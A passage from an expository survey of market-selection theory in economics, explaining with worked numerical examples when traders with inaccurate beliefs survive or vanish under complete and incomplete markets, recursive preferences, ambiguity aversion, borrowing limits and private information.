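More surprisingly, the Bayesian can never drive out the under-reacting trader, even when the truth is on the list. From equal starting wealth, the under-reacting trader always has at least

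(smallest initial weight)^(1/α)

times the Bayesian's wealth, on every path. With two equally likely models and α at 0.2, this is one thirty-second. With α at 0.1 it is about a thousandth, so stronger under-reaction can be expensive even though it is never fatal against this rival.

The under-reacting trader may do worse against rivals other than a Bayesian with the same list of models. When the truth is a mixture of the listed models, the trader's weights shift with every outcome, so the forecast keeps fluctuating around 0.7 without converging. The trader loses a roughly constant amount per period on average, and the uniform-prior trader, whose total losses grow only as ½ ln t, eventually drives them out. If the truth is on the list, the under-reacting trader learns it quickly and the uniform-prior trader vanishes.

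It is also debatable whether the under-reacting trader departs from Bayes' rule. Massari assumes that the trader foresees their own future forecasts and plans accordingly, which avoids Dutch books. Some prior over paths then yields exactly these forecasts, as is true of any forecasting rule. That prior differs from the one an experimenter would attribute to someone who had been told that the probability is either 0.6 or 0.85.

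### How opposite errors can survive together

Wealth can behave like the weights in an under-reacting trader's mind. In the market with only the 0.6 and 0.85 traders, the 0.6 trader ended up with all the wealth and the price settled at 0.6. In *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, Pietro Dindo and Filippo Massari change one assumption, so that each trader's forecast mixes a fixed personal opinion with a market consensus. With logarithmic utility and constant total consumption, the consensus is the price and the traders are fractional Kelly bettors.

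Suppose each trader's forecast gives a weight of 0.2 to their own opinion and 0.8 to the price. If the 0.6 trader owns nearly everything, the price is about 0.6, and the other trader forecasts 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.65. This is closer to the truth than 0.6, so the poorer trader gains. If the 0.85 trader owns nearly everything, the 0.6 trader forecasts 0.80, which is also closer to the truth than the richer trader's 0.85. Neither trader can take over, because a trader who has lost nearly everything has an opinion that errs in the opposite direction from the price, which makes their forecast the more accurate one.

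Wealth shares change by the same formula as the under-reacting trader's weights on the two models, so the same condition applies. Both traders survive as long as they give their own opinions a weight below about 0.75.

With a weight of 0.2, the average price is about 0.69 under an approximation, and the price typically differs from the truth by about 0.04. Its average relative entropy is about 0.004, compared with 0.022 for a constant forecast of 0.6, so the price is more accurate than either personal opinion. The traders' actual forecasts, which include the price, are on average exactly as accurate as the price, because the traders would vanish from the market if their forecasts were less accurate.

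*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* also proves that the accuracy of the consensus can be self-fulfilling. If traders with opinions on both sides of the truth give those opinions less and less weight, the loss from using the consensus as a forecast tends to zero, even though nobody knows the true probability. In the example, reducing the weight from 0.2 to 0.05 roughly halves the typical deviation of the price, to about 0.02. But traders who nearly agree bet little against each other, so wealth moves slowly, and a price that starts far from the truth can take a long time to approach it. If all traders ignored their own opinions, nothing would determine the price.

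Attitudes to risk matter again when traders take their consensus from prices. Prices are at least as accurate as an average of beliefs that corrects for risk attitudes if the surviving traders are more cautious than logarithmic utility implies, and at most as accurate if they are less cautious. The existing proof that prices are more accurate than every individual opinion does not cover the less cautious case.

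The result requires errors in opposite directions. If the traders' opinions were 0.5 and 0.6, the best mixture would be 0.6 alone, and the price could not improve on it. The result also requires that nobody in the market knows the truth or learns it. If the uniform-prior trader joined the 0.6 and 0.85 traders, that trader's average loss from learning would fall below the price's average loss of about 0.004 per period after about a thousand periods, and the trader would gradually take over the market. As the price approached 0.7, the other two would still give a fifth of the weight to their own opinions, so they would vanish.

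## When risk-taking and preferences favour the wrong trader

According to the theorems for complete markets, taking more risk gives traders no lasting advantage. But some economists reasonably thought that overconfident traders might grow richer than accurate ones, because overconfident traders take more risk and risky investments tend to pay more on average.

### The case for the overconfident

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) formalised this argument in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*. In their model, two assets pay the same certain dividend. Anyone can exchange a unit of the first for a unit of consumption, so its price is always 1. The second is in fixed supply, so its price depends on demand. Investors buy assets when young and sell them to the next generation when old. Some are noise traders, who misjudge next period's price by an amount that varies randomly between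 generations. The others make no such error, but they cannot know how optimistic the next generation of noise traders will be. This makes the second asset risky despite its certain dividend, so rational investors do not bet enough to correct its price.

Suppose half the investors are noise traders, and each investor would hold one unit of the risky asset if they expected an extra return of 4 per cent. If the noise traders overestimate the return by 2 percentage points, they bid up the price until the true expected extra return is only 3 per cent. They then hold 1.25 units each and the rational investors 0.75, so on average the noise traders earn 3.75 per cent of a unit's price from this risk and the rational investors 2.25 per cent. If the noise traders overestimate the return by more than 8 points, the extra return becomes negative and they earn less than the rational investors, as they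 also do if they are pessimistic. Noise traders therefore need to be moderately optimistic on average to earn more than rational investors.

This model cannot show whether noise traders survive, because it fixes their share of the population. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) studied their survival in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, using traders who misjudge how variable returns are and do not affect prices. These traders can come to dominate, in the sense that they eventually hold a high share of total wealth with a probability close to one, even though they take excessive risks and consume more. De Long and colleagues concluded that the case against the long-run survival of noise traders was less clear-cut than people commonly supposed.

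### Average return against growth

Blume and Easley reply that a high average return does not ensure survival, which depends on the average growth of the logarithm of wealth. One trader can have a higher average return than another but lower average growth in log wealth. For example, two traders might face the same even-money bets as Kelly's gambler, with a true probability of 0.7 for "yes". One always puts 70 per cent of their wealth on "yes" and the rest on "no". The other always puts 85 per cent on "yes" and the rest on "no". Neither consumes anything.

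| Share bet on "yes" | Average return per period | Log growth per period | Expected wealth after 100 periods | Wealth after 70 "yes" in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 16% | 8.2% | 2.8 million | about 3,700 |
| 0.85 | 28% | 1.0% | 53 billion | about 2.8 |

*Starting wealth is 1.*

The bolder trader's expected wealth is about 19,000 times as high as the other trader's, but it comes almost entirely from histories with around 93 "yes" periods in 100. The chance of 93 or more is less than 2 in 100 million. The bolder trader is richer after 100 periods only if "yes" has occurred at least 79 times, and the chance of that is about 3 per cent.

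However, overconfidence can raise growth if it offsets caution. At the same even odds, a trader who knows the truth and has the cautious utility −1/c² bets only 57 per cent on "yes", and their wealth grows by about 4.7 per cent per period before consumption. A trader with the same utility who believes the probability is 0.85 bets 64 per cent. This is closer to the 70 per cent that maximises growth, so their wealth grows by about 7.4 per cent.

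The overconfident trader loses this advantage when both traders can choose how much to save. The overconfident trader expects excellent returns, and people this cautious respond to good prospects by consuming more. With a discount factor of 0.95, the overconfident trader would save about 92 per cent of their wealth each period, while the correct trader would save about 96 per cent. Blume and Easley's formulas for the best plans imply that the overconfident trader's log relative wealth falls by about 0.024 per period, which is their relative entropy of 0.072 divided by 3, the measure of risk aversion for this utility.

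The fixed odds also favour the overconfident. Blume and Easley object that the traders in the 1991 model do not really trade with one another. If overconfident traders dominated an actual market, prices would reflect their beliefs, and accurate traders could profit from the mispricing. Suppose the two cautious traders save the same fraction of their wealth but set the price by trading with each other, and the total available to consume is constant. When the overconfident trader owns nearly everything, the price of "yes" is about 0.85, and that trader's log relative wealth falls by about 0.038 per period. When the overconfident trader owns almost nothing, the price is about 0.7, and their log relative wealth falls by about 0.009 per period. The overconfident trader therefore cannot take over this market, even though their wealth would grow faster than the other trader's at fixed even odds.

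### Many traders or many periods

De Long and colleagues gave another argument that noise traders can survive. Most may do badly, but if their luck is independent, a few will do extremely well and could raise the group's wealth. Blume and Easley call this an instructive misuse of the law of large numbers, because the result depends on whether the number of traders or the number of periods goes to infinity first.

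In one model, each trader bets on their own coin. If there are infinitely many traders, the average wealth in each group equals its expected wealth, which grows by 28 per cent per period for the 0.85 bettors and 16 per cent for the 0.70 bettors. The 0.85 group therefore ends up with nearly all the wealth. With any fixed, finite number of traders, each 0.85 bettor's wealth eventually becomes negligible compared with each 0.70 bettor's, so the 0.85 group's total wealth becomes negligible too.

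Blume and Easley take the finite case to be the relevant one, since no economy has infinitely many traders. But if the groups are large, the 0.85 group can stay ahead for a long time. By a rough estimate, with 1,000 traders of each kind, the 0.70 group typically overtakes the 0.85 group after about 300 periods. With a million of each kind, it takes about 700. The delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of traders, so the luck of a few traders can matter over a realistic horizon, but it doesn't protect their group permanently.

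### Growth makes the shape of utility matter

Preferences affect survival when total consumption grows without limit. The proof for bounded economies requires the winning trader's marginal utility to stay above some positive number. Without a bound on consumption, marginal utility can fall towards zero, and the proof no longer works.

Blume and Easley illustrate this with traders whose marginal utility from consuming c is c^(−γ). The number γ is the trader's *relative risk aversion*, the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1 per cent. It is 1 for logarithmic utility and 3 for the utility −1/c². Let total consumption at date t be e^(gt), so that g is its growth rate, and let aᵢ be trader i's share. Trader i's marginal utility is then

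(aᵢ × e^(gt))^(−γᵢ) = aᵢ^(−γᵢ) × e^(−γᵢgt).

As before, the ratio of two traders' marginal utilities must match the ratio of their discounted probabilities. Taking logarithms, dividing by t and letting t grow gives

−γᵢ × ln(aᵢ)/t + γⱼ × ln(aⱼ)/t → (sⱼ − γⱼg) − (sᵢ − γᵢg),

where s is the basic survival index. If the right-hand side is positive, trader i's share must converge to zero, because j's share cannot exceed 1. The index for a growing economy is therefore

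ln(discount factor) − relative entropy − γ × growth rate,

and the trader with the highest value takes over.

For example, let the 0.6 trader have logarithmic utility and the 0.7 trader have a relative risk aversion of 2, with equal discount factors. The 0.6 trader's error puts them at a disadvantage of 0.0216 per period. If the economy grows by more than about 2.2 per cent per period, the 0.7 trader's higher risk aversion is a larger disadvantage, and the trader with the wrong forecast takes over. If growth is 3 per cent, the 0.7 trader's share of the economy falls towards zero by about 0.4 per cent per period, although their consumption grows without limit at about 2.6 per cent per period.

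In a growing economy, higher risk aversion acts like impatience. If the economy grows at 3 per cent and a trader's consumption keeps pace, the value of extra consumption to that trader falls by 3 per cent each period with logarithmic utility, and by 6 per cent with a relative risk aversion (γ) of 2. The more risk-averse trader therefore has more reason to consume early. Blume and Easley point out that the same would happen without any uncertainty, so "risk aversion" is a misleading name for what matters here. In a shrinking economy, the effect reverses and a higher γ helps a trader survive.

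### Yan's index

Hongjun Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) treats a growing economy in which some investors misjudge the average growth rate. The index there measures costs, so only an investor with the lowest value survives. In continuous time it is

discount rate + ½ω² + γ × growth rate of log total consumption.

The discount rate is minus the logarithm of the discount factor, so a higher rate means less patience. The error ω is the mistake in the growth forecast divided by the volatility of growth, and ½ω² is the relative entropy per unit of time. Changing the signs gives the index for the growing economy above.

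If log consumption grows by 2 per cent a year with a volatility of 2 per cent, an investor who overestimates growth by half a percentage point has an ω of 0.25, and the penalty for this error is about 0.031. A difference in relative risk aversion of about 1.6 has the same effect on survival. An optimist with a risk aversion of 1 would therefore drive out an equally patient investor who knows the true growth rate but has a risk aversion of 3.

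*Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) extends the analysis to investors who learn and who judge their consumption against a standard of living that follows the economy. This comparison changes their effective risk aversion. Among otherwise identical investors in a growing economy, the one with the lowest effective risk aversion survives. Comparing more strongly therefore helps an investor survive if ordinary risk aversion is above 1, because the rising standard keeps extra consumption valuable as the economy grows, while comparing less strongly helps if it is below 1.

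Muraviev also finds that learning from a public signal does not always favour investors who recognise that it is informative. When some investors overrate the signal and others underrate it, one who wrongly dismisses it as pure noise may survive while one who greatly overrates it vanishes, because dismissing the signal is the less harmful error.

### When growth does not rescue an error

Growth alone does not save a trader with inaccurate beliefs. A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Kogan, Ross and colleagues shows that market selection holds if either total consumption or relative risk aversion is bounded. *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, 2013) makes clear that the result for bounded risk aversion concerns traders with identical preferences. It therefore does not contradict the example in which the 0.6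 trader took over, even though both traders there had constant risk aversion.

If traders share a utility function whose relative risk aversion never exceeds K, one trader's marginal utility can be M times another's only if the other consumes at least M^(1/K) times as much. Accumulated forecast errors make M grow without limit, so the less accurate trader's share of consumption converges to zero, however fast the economy grows.

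Without a bound on risk aversion, both traders can survive. Under the exponential utility −e^(−c), similar to the one De Long and colleagues used in their 1990 model, relative risk aversion rises in proportion to consumption. The ratio of two traders' marginal utilities then depends on the difference between their consumption levels, so the 0.7 trader's lead over the 0.6 trader grows by only about 0.0216 units per period. Suppose both start with 5 units and total consumption grows by 1 per cent per period. After 100 periods, if "yes" has occurred 70 times, the 0.6 trader consumes about 46 per cent of the total. After 1,000 periods with 700 occurrences, the lead is about 22 units out of a total of more than 200,000, so their shares are almost equal. As the traders grow richer, they stake ever smaller fractions of their wealth on their disagreement. According to Kogan and colleagues, survival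 in such economies depends on how forecast errors compare with attitudes to risk.

Majumdar (2026), in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, studies a dogmatic investor who is optimistic at some times and pessimistic at others. The investor and a rational rival have the same patience and constant relative risk aversion, and the economy may grow. The dogmatist vanishes if and only if the sum of squared forecast errors grows without limit, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. If the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, counting from the first year, the sum stays finite and the dogmatist survives, but if it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, the dogmatist vanishes.

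### Separating risk from time

Even traders with identical preferences and equal patience may coexist if their lifetime utility is not simply the sum of their utility at each date. Standard utility uses one number for both dislike of risk and reluctance to shift consumption between dates. Economists measure willingness to shift consumption by the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, which is how many percentage points planned consumption growth rises when the interest rate rises by one point. Under standard utility, this elasticity is always 1 divided by relative risk aversion, so a person with a risk aversion of 5 must have an elasticity of 0.2.

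*Epstein–Zin preferences* allow risk aversion and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution to vary independently. A person with these preferences first uses their risk aversion to reduce the uncertain future to a certain amount they would consider equally good. They then use their elasticity to weigh this amount against consumption today. Asset-pricing economists often use these preferences because they fit the data on returns better.

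Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, shows that traders with inaccurate beliefs can survive or take over under these preferences. Borovička considers a trader who has lost almost everything. The other trader then sets prices as if alone, because they must hold nearly all the assets and do nearly all the consuming. If the poor trader's log wealth grows faster than the rich trader's at those prices, the poor trader recovers. Repeating the calculation with the roles reversed shows whether both survive.

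This method also works for the 0.6 and 0.7 traders when total consumption is constant. Suppose both have a discount factor of 0.95, a risk aversion of 1 and an elasticity of 3. If the 0.7 trader owns nearly everything, the price of "yes" is 0.7, ignoring interest, and the 0.6 trader loses about 0.0216 per period through bad bets. But by their own probabilities, the 0.6 trader expects to gain about 0.0226. With an elasticity of 3, this makes them save about 99.4 per cent of their wealth instead of 95 per cent, which adds about 0.045 per period. Their net gain is about 0.024, so they recover. When the 0.7 trader is the poor one, they also recover, because they gain from both better bets and higher saving, so neither trader can drive out the other.

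If the elasticity were 1, as with logarithmic utility, both traders would save 95 per cent and the 0.6 trader would vanish. The 0.6 trader can recover only if the elasticity is above about 1.96. The market in this example is complete and the total never changes, so additive utility is the only premise of the basic theorem that fails.

### Three effects on a poor trader's wealth

Borovička's own model has a growing economy, with a share that pays out total consumption and a riskless bond. One trader knows the average growth rate, and the other is permanently optimistic. Let σ be the volatility of growth, γ risk aversion, ψ the elasticity, and ω the optimist's error divided by σ, as in Yan's index. When the optimist is poor, QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* gives the growth of their log wealth relative to the other trader's as

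ωσ − (ω/γ) × (σ + ω/(2γ)) + (ψ − 1) × (ωσ + ω²/(2γ)).

The first term is the risk premium that the optimist earns by holding more of the share. The second is the reduction in log growth from speculation, which makes returns more volatile. The third comes from saving. Because the optimist expects high returns, they save more than the other trader if the elasticity is above 1 and less if it is below 1.

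In this example, volatility is 2 per cent, risk aversion is 5, and an optimist overestimates growth by half a percentage point a year. When the optimist is poor, they borrow to hold shares worth 3.5 times their wealth. The correct trader, when poor, considers the share overpriced and sells short shares worth 1.5 times their wealth. The table gives the poor trader's advantage in log growth over the rich one, in percentage points per year.

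| | Optimist is poor | Correct trader is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Risk premium and mispricing | +0.500 | +0.750 |
| Speculative volatility | −0.225 | −0.025 |
| Saving, if the elasticity is 1.5 | +0.563 | +0.063 |
| **Total** | **+0.838** | **+0.788** |
| Saving, if the elasticity is 0.2 | −0.900 | −0.100 |
| **Total under standard utility** | **−0.625** | **+0.625** |

With an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1.5, whichever trader becomes poor recovers, so both survive. Under standard utility, this level of risk aversion implies an elasticity of 0.2. The optimist then earns more on their investments than the correct trader but consumes so much more that they do not survive. Risk aversion does not affect survival in the standard theorem because raising it restrains a trader's bets but also lowers the elasticity, and the two effects cancel out.

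### Who survives under these preferences

Adding the two traders' advantages when poor gives

(ω²/γ) × (ψ − 1/γ).

Both traders can survive only if this sum is positive, which requires risk aversion greater than 1/ψ. People with such preferences would rather learn about an uncertain future early than late. If risk aversion is less than 1/ψ, each trader's share of wealth may tend to shrink when that trader is poor, and which one takes over then depends on early luck. If risk aversion equals 1/ψ, as under standard utility, the trader with more accurate beliefs takes over.

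These conditions do not guarantee either coexistence or a winner chosen by luck. QuantEcon works out the ranges for an elasticity of about 1.5 and the same optimist:

| Risk aversion | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| below 0.39 | either trader takes over, depending on luck |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | the correct trader takes over |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | both survive |
| above 10.7 | the optimist takes over |

At very low risk aversion, a trader who falls behind makes very risky bets, and the volatility makes further losses likely. Very high risk aversion makes the two traders' portfolios similar but raises the reward for holding shares. The optimist still holds slightly more shares and earns this reward, while the trader with correct beliefs has too little reason to save more.

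Whether a trader recovers depends on the direction of the error as well as its size. With a risk aversion of 5, the poor optimist recovers if the elasticity is above about 0.76, while a pessimist who underestimates growth by the same half point needs an elasticity above 5.2. The pessimist sells shares short and so pays the risk premium instead of earning it, and only a very strong saving response can make up for that.

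If total consumption is constant and two traders disagree only about a random signal on which they can bet, Borovička's formulas imply that both survive, however large the error, when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution exceeds 1 + 1/γ, where γ is risk aversion. For a risk aversion of 5, an elasticity above 1.2 is enough. A trader with a more extreme belief loses more on bad bets, but also expects higher returns and therefore saves more.

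Borovička argues that economists should treat lasting disagreement as a natural outcome, because much research on asset prices uses parameter values in the region where both traders survive. This evidence is indirect, since researchers chose these values partly to match asset returns, but it weakens the presumption that a complete market removes error. The surviving trader's error may leave them worse off, judged by the true probabilities, but it also makes them save.

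### Traders who prepare for the worst

Some traders consider several sets of probabilities possible and choose the plan whose worst-case expected utility is highest. People who prefer known odds to unknown ones in the urn experiment behave this way. Condie (2008), in *Living with ambiguity*, asks whether such traders survive alongside traders who maximise expected utility and know the true probabilities.

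Suppose a cautious trader of this kind thinks the probability of "yes" may be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, and total consumption is the same in both states. The 0.7 trader is also in the market, and the price of "yes" is 0.7. The cautious trader assumes the probability of "yes" is 0.6 when judging a bet on "yes" and 0.8 when judging a bet on "no", so both bets look too expensive. They make neither bet and hold a riskless position. Since they never lose to the 0.7 trader, they survive, but they have no effect on the price.

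In Beker's summary of the result, a cautious trader survives beside a correct one only with full insurance and a true probability strictly inside the range the cautious trader considers. If that range were 0.75 to 0.85, "yes" would look cheap at 0.7 even in the worst case. The trader would bet like someone with a fixed forecast of 0.75, and would vanish.

Full insurance is costly when total consumption varies. In the earlier economy with twice as much to consume after "yes" as after "no", the price of "yes" is about 0.54 if the 0.7 trader has logarithmic utility and owns nearly everything. The cautious trader with the range from 0.6 to 0.8 finds "yes" attractive at that price even if its probability is only 0.6. They therefore put 60 per cent of their savings into it, exactly as the 0.6 trader does, and lose about 0.022 per period in log relative wealth.

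A wider range makes the cautious trader do worse. If they consider anything from 0.5 to 0.8 possible, neither side of the bet looks attractive at 0.54, so they stay fully insured. The 0.7 trader bears all the risk and earns the reward for it, while the cautious trader loses about 0.054 per period. Blume and Easley conclude from Condie's results that when a correct trader is present, such cautious traders either vanish or survive without affecting prices in the long run.

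Traders with a milder form of the same caution weigh the possible probabilities against one another instead of considering only the worst. *Survival with ambiguity* finds that these traders also survive without affecting long-run prices if total consumption carries no risk, or if their uncertainty about the probabilities fades with time. Otherwise, unless they are fully insured, they act as if they had wrong beliefs and a different discount factor. This effective discount factor may be higher than their actual one, and the extra patience then works against the disadvantage of the wrong beliefs.

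## When missing markets protect the wrong trader

In a complete market, a trader who knows the true probabilities can bet against a rival's error at every date. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, name incomplete markets as one condition under which selection can fail. If the available assets do not allow traders to bet on what they disagree about, a trader's error may affect only how much that trader saves. A trader who saves too much because of a wrong forecast can then grow richer than one who knows the true probabilities.

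### An error that only changes saving

Suppose the four traders in the running example can buy only one asset. Each unit invested becomes 1.2 units after a "yes" and 0.8 after a "no", and anyone can invest any amount on these terms. Since all four hold the same asset, nobody can gain on the others by choosing a better portfolio, but their forecasts still affect how much of their wealth they save. The table assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and compares two utility functions. Traders with utility √c are less cautious than traders with logarithmic utility, and traders with utility −1/c are more cautious.

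| Forecast of "yes" | Saving rate with √c | Gain on the 0.7 trader | Saving rate with −1/c | Gain on the 0.7 trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.2% | −0.079 | 96.8% | +0.042 |
| 0.6 | 83.5% | −0.039 | 94.9% | +0.021 |
| 0.7 | 86.8% | 0 | 92.9% | 0 |
| 0.85 | 91.9% | +0.057 | 89.8% | −0.034 |

*Gains are changes in log relative wealth per period.*

With utility √c, traders who expect good returns save more, so the 0.85 trader outgrows everyone else. With utility −1/c, traders who expect good returns consume more now, so the 0.5 trader outgrows the others despite having the least accurate forecast of the four. With logarithmic utility, everyone would save 90 per cent and their shares of wealth would never change. The trader who knows the truth does not outgrow all the others in any of these cases. Luck does not change their shares either, because the same outcomes affect everyone's investments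 equally.

### Blume and Easley's optimist

Blume and Easley model an economy with this effect. Two traders buy an asset from a third. The asset always returns 2 for each unit invested. One buyer knows this, while the other, an optimist, is always certain that it will return 3. Both buyers have utility √c and a discount factor of about 0.354, and neither has any income after the start.

Such a trader saves a fraction of their wealth equal to the square of the discount factor, here 1/8, times the return they expect. The correct trader therefore saves 25 per cent and the optimist 37.5 per cent. Both then earn the true return of 2, so the optimist's wealth rises by a factor of 1.5 per period relative to the correct trader's. If they have equal wealth in period 1, the correct trader's share of their joint wealth in period t is

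1 / (1 + 1.5^(t − 1)).

This is 50 per cent in period 1, about 16 per cent in period 5 and about 2.5 per cent in period 10.

At these saving rates, the correct trader's wealth halves every period and the optimist's falls by a quarter, so the optimist overtakes the correct trader but doesn't keep a lasting share of the whole economy. If both were slightly more patient, with a discount factor of about 0.41, and the return stayed at 2, the optimist would save half of their wealth and keep it constant, while the correct trader would save a third and their wealth would shrink toward zero.

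Now suppose the two could also trade an Arrow security that pays only if the return is 3. The optimist considers a return of 2 impossible, so they would give up everything they own in that event for more of this security. The correct trader would be equally happy to sell it, knowing that it will never pay. Since each is certain of being right, both would want to bet without limit, and no equilibrium exists. Blume and Easley's 2006 paper contains a more complicated version in which the traders' beliefs overlap, the extra securities complete the market, and the optimist vanishes.

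Blume and Easley concede that the example is contrived. They fixed the returns at 2 and 3, worked out how much the buyers would save, and then chose an income that would make the third trader supply the asset. They argue that the optimist survives because the informed trader cannot bet against the optimist, which does not depend on the particular numbers. This shows that selection can fail, but not how often it does. They add that selection can also fail when optimists bid up an asset's price so far that traders who know its true value prefer to consume now, and so save too little to survive.

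### A correct trader who vanishes

Mailath and Sandroni (2000), in *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information*, note that if all traders have logarithmic utility and live entirely off their investments, those with wrong beliefs accumulate less wealth than those with correct beliefs, even in incomplete markets. Equally patient traders save at the same rate, so their wealth grows at different rates only if they choose different portfolios, which they can't do when there is a single asset.

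This protection can disappear if a rival has future income. Beker and Chattopadhyay (2009), in *Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium*, study economies with two traders and one asset that pays out after one period. In their leading example, one trader, the saver, has logarithmic utility and owns goods only at the start. The other, the earner, receives all later income. The asset pays an amount equal to next period's total income, and the earner borrows by selling it to the saver.

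For example, let total income be 2 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". Both traders know that the probability of "yes" is 0.7, both have a discount factor of 0.9, and the earner's utility is −1/c. In a complete market, both would survive. With the single asset, let x be the saver's share of total consumption. Beker and Chattopadhyay's equations imply that each period multiplies

x / (1 − x)²

by about 0.77 if income is high and by about 1.54 if it is low. The expected multiplier is exactly 1, but its expected logarithm is −0.054. By the law of large numbers, the saver's share therefore converges to zero. The saver always reinvests 90 per cent of their wealth, so they have most to invest when income is high and the asset is expensive, and least when it is cheap.

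The saver would vanish even if they were more patient than the earner, as long as the saver's discount factor was below about 0.95. The saver's forecast makes no difference, because with logarithmic utility and only one asset it affects none of their decisions, but the earner's forecast does matter. If the earner put the probability of "yes" at 0.6, the expected logarithm would fall to −0.129, so the earner would drive out a saver who knows the truth, and would do so faster than an earner with a correct forecast. If the earner put the probability at 0.85, the saver would take over.

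Beker and Chattopadhyay conclude that no measure of belief accuracy can determine who survives in such markets. Any such measure must give correct beliefs the best score, but the saver has correct beliefs and vanishes. Blume and Easley report the same conclusion from an earlier version of this work, in which people could trade money and one risky asset.

### How general the failure is

When two equally patient traders with correct beliefs trade in a complete market, each trader's consumption always stays above some positive level. Beker and Chattopadhyay prove that this is impossible if missing markets continue to affect the traders. Either one trader's consumption converges to zero, or each trader's consumption repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem also covers some traders with different beliefs, provided that events don't make either belief infinitely less likely than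 the other.

When markets are incomplete, a regular income usually keeps a trader from vanishing. If incomes depend on a process with finitely many states and always stay above some positive level, and if debts cannot grow without limit, then in most such economies neither trader can vanish, however patient they are and whatever fixed forecasts they hold. A vanishing trader would have to carry a heavy debt through arbitrarily long runs of the same state. That debt would stay within bounds only if it remained at one exact level, which incomes allow only by coincidence. So a trader with a wrong forecast and a regular income can survive against a rival, even if the same trader would vanish in a complete market.

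If incomes can depend on the whole history, a trader can again vanish. Beker and Chattopadhyay construct many economies in which a trader with correct beliefs and a positive income vanishes, including some where the only asset is a bond.

Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, give a different reason why selection fails. When few assets are traded, traders with different beliefs can make exactly the same decisions. Suppose a trader with logarithmic utility will have an income of 1, 2 or 4 next period, and can trade only a riskless bond. An extra unit of income would be worth 1, 1/2 or 1/4 to them, respectively. If the true probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the expected value of that unit is 0.5. A trader who believes the probabilities are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 also arrives at 0.5, so at the same bond price they choose the same holdings as they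 would with correct beliefs, and the error does them no harm. In a complete market, the same error would lower their log-likelihood by about 0.19 per period, and they would vanish if an equally patient rival knew the truth.

Coury and Sciubba show that if enough securities are repeatedly missing, every survivor's behaviour is also consistent with some belief that never converges to the truth. A trader's survival therefore does not show that their beliefs are correct.

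A trader can also survive with an error that affects prices. Coury and Sciubba start with two identical traders, who have no reason to trade and consume their incomes. Suppose both have the incomes in the example and a discount factor of 0.95, and one then becomes less patient, with a discount factor of 0.90. That trader would now like to borrow. But if the trader also becomes pessimistic and puts the probabilities at about 0.25, 0.36 and 0.39, an extra unit next period is worth about 0.528 to them before discounting. Since 0.90 × 0.528 is about the same as the rival's 0.95 × 0.5, the two still do not want to trade. The pessimistic trader survives despite being less patient and less accurate than the rival. If that trader learned the truth, they would try to borrow, and the price of the bond would change. This result is narrower than Beker and Chattopadhyay's, because it relies on two traders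 with identical incomes who never trade.

### When only a bond trades

In *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov (2013) compare people who know the process that generates incomes with others who learn about it by Bayes' rule. The learners lose wealth to the informed people in a complete market, but gain wealth from them when some Arrow securities are missing.

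Blume and colleagues simulate a simpler case with fixed forecasts. Two people share a total income of 1 each period. One receives two-thirds and the other one-third, and each is equally likely to receive the larger share. One person knows these odds, while the other, a pessimist, puts the probability of receiving the smaller share at 0.55. Both have utility −1/c, where c is consumption, and a discount factor of 0.96.

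In a complete market, the pessimist's average consumption falls from 0.493 to 0.432 over 100 periods, and they end up owing about three years' average income. If the two traders can trade only a riskless bond, the pessimist's average consumption rises from 0.492 to 0.526, and they accumulate savings worth about 1.8 years' income. The pessimist buys bonds as a precaution against bad luck, and the other trader cannot bet that bad luck will be rarer than the pessimist expects. The extra wealth does not make the pessimist better off when judged by the true probabilities, because they postpone too much consumption.

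### Limits on borrowing

A strict limit on debt stops losing traders from pledging nearly all of their future income, so their consumption does not fall towards zero. Suppose that in the same economy all Arrow securities trade, but nobody may owe more than 1 unit, which is two years' average income. A trader at the limit who receives the low income of one-third can renew the debt, pay interest of about 0.04, and still consume about 0.29.

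Blume and colleagues compare this strict limit with a generous one of 16 years' income in a simulation of 10,000 periods. Under the generous limit, the pessimist consumes 0.284 on average and owes about ten and a half years' income. Under the strict limit, they consume 0.483 and owe about three months' income. The price of a riskless bond is about four times as variable under the strict limit. A tax on transactions protects a trader less because it slows their losses but doesn't guarantee them a minimum level of consumption.

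Such limits can arise without a regulator. In Tsyrennikov's *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Wealth Distribution and Asset Markets with Risk of Default*, people can trade every Arrow security but may refuse to pay what they owe. Lenders therefore allow only debts that borrowers will choose to repay. These limits are always active because people with different beliefs want to make large bets.

If borrowers default, lenders bear the loss. *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (Datta and Sethi, 2023) models an economy where the only assets are risky bonds and cash. Wealth moves towards optimists when borrowers repay in full and towards pessimists when many default. A long run of repayments can therefore enrich people who underestimate the risk of default.

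### Private information

Traders can also disagree because some have information that others lack. Mailath and Sandroni study three traders who have correct beliefs and logarithmic utility. In each period, some of the three receive a signal about the next dividend, and all three learn what they can from prices. A fourth trader trades on random beliefs and always holds a fixed share of total wealth, which keeps prices from revealing everything.

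Suppose the probability of a high dividend is 0.7 after a good signal, 0.3 after a bad one, and 0.5 without a signal. If prices revealed nothing, an uninformed trader would lose about 0.082 per period in log wealth relative to an informed one, just as the 0.5 trader does against the 0.7 trader. But as informed traders grow richer, their purchases move the price more. Once they are rich enough, uninformed traders can infer the signal from the price, and the informed traders' advantage disappears. A trader with a wrong fixed forecast remains at a disadvantage because they do not learn from the price.

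Who survives depends on how much of the wealth the random trader holds:

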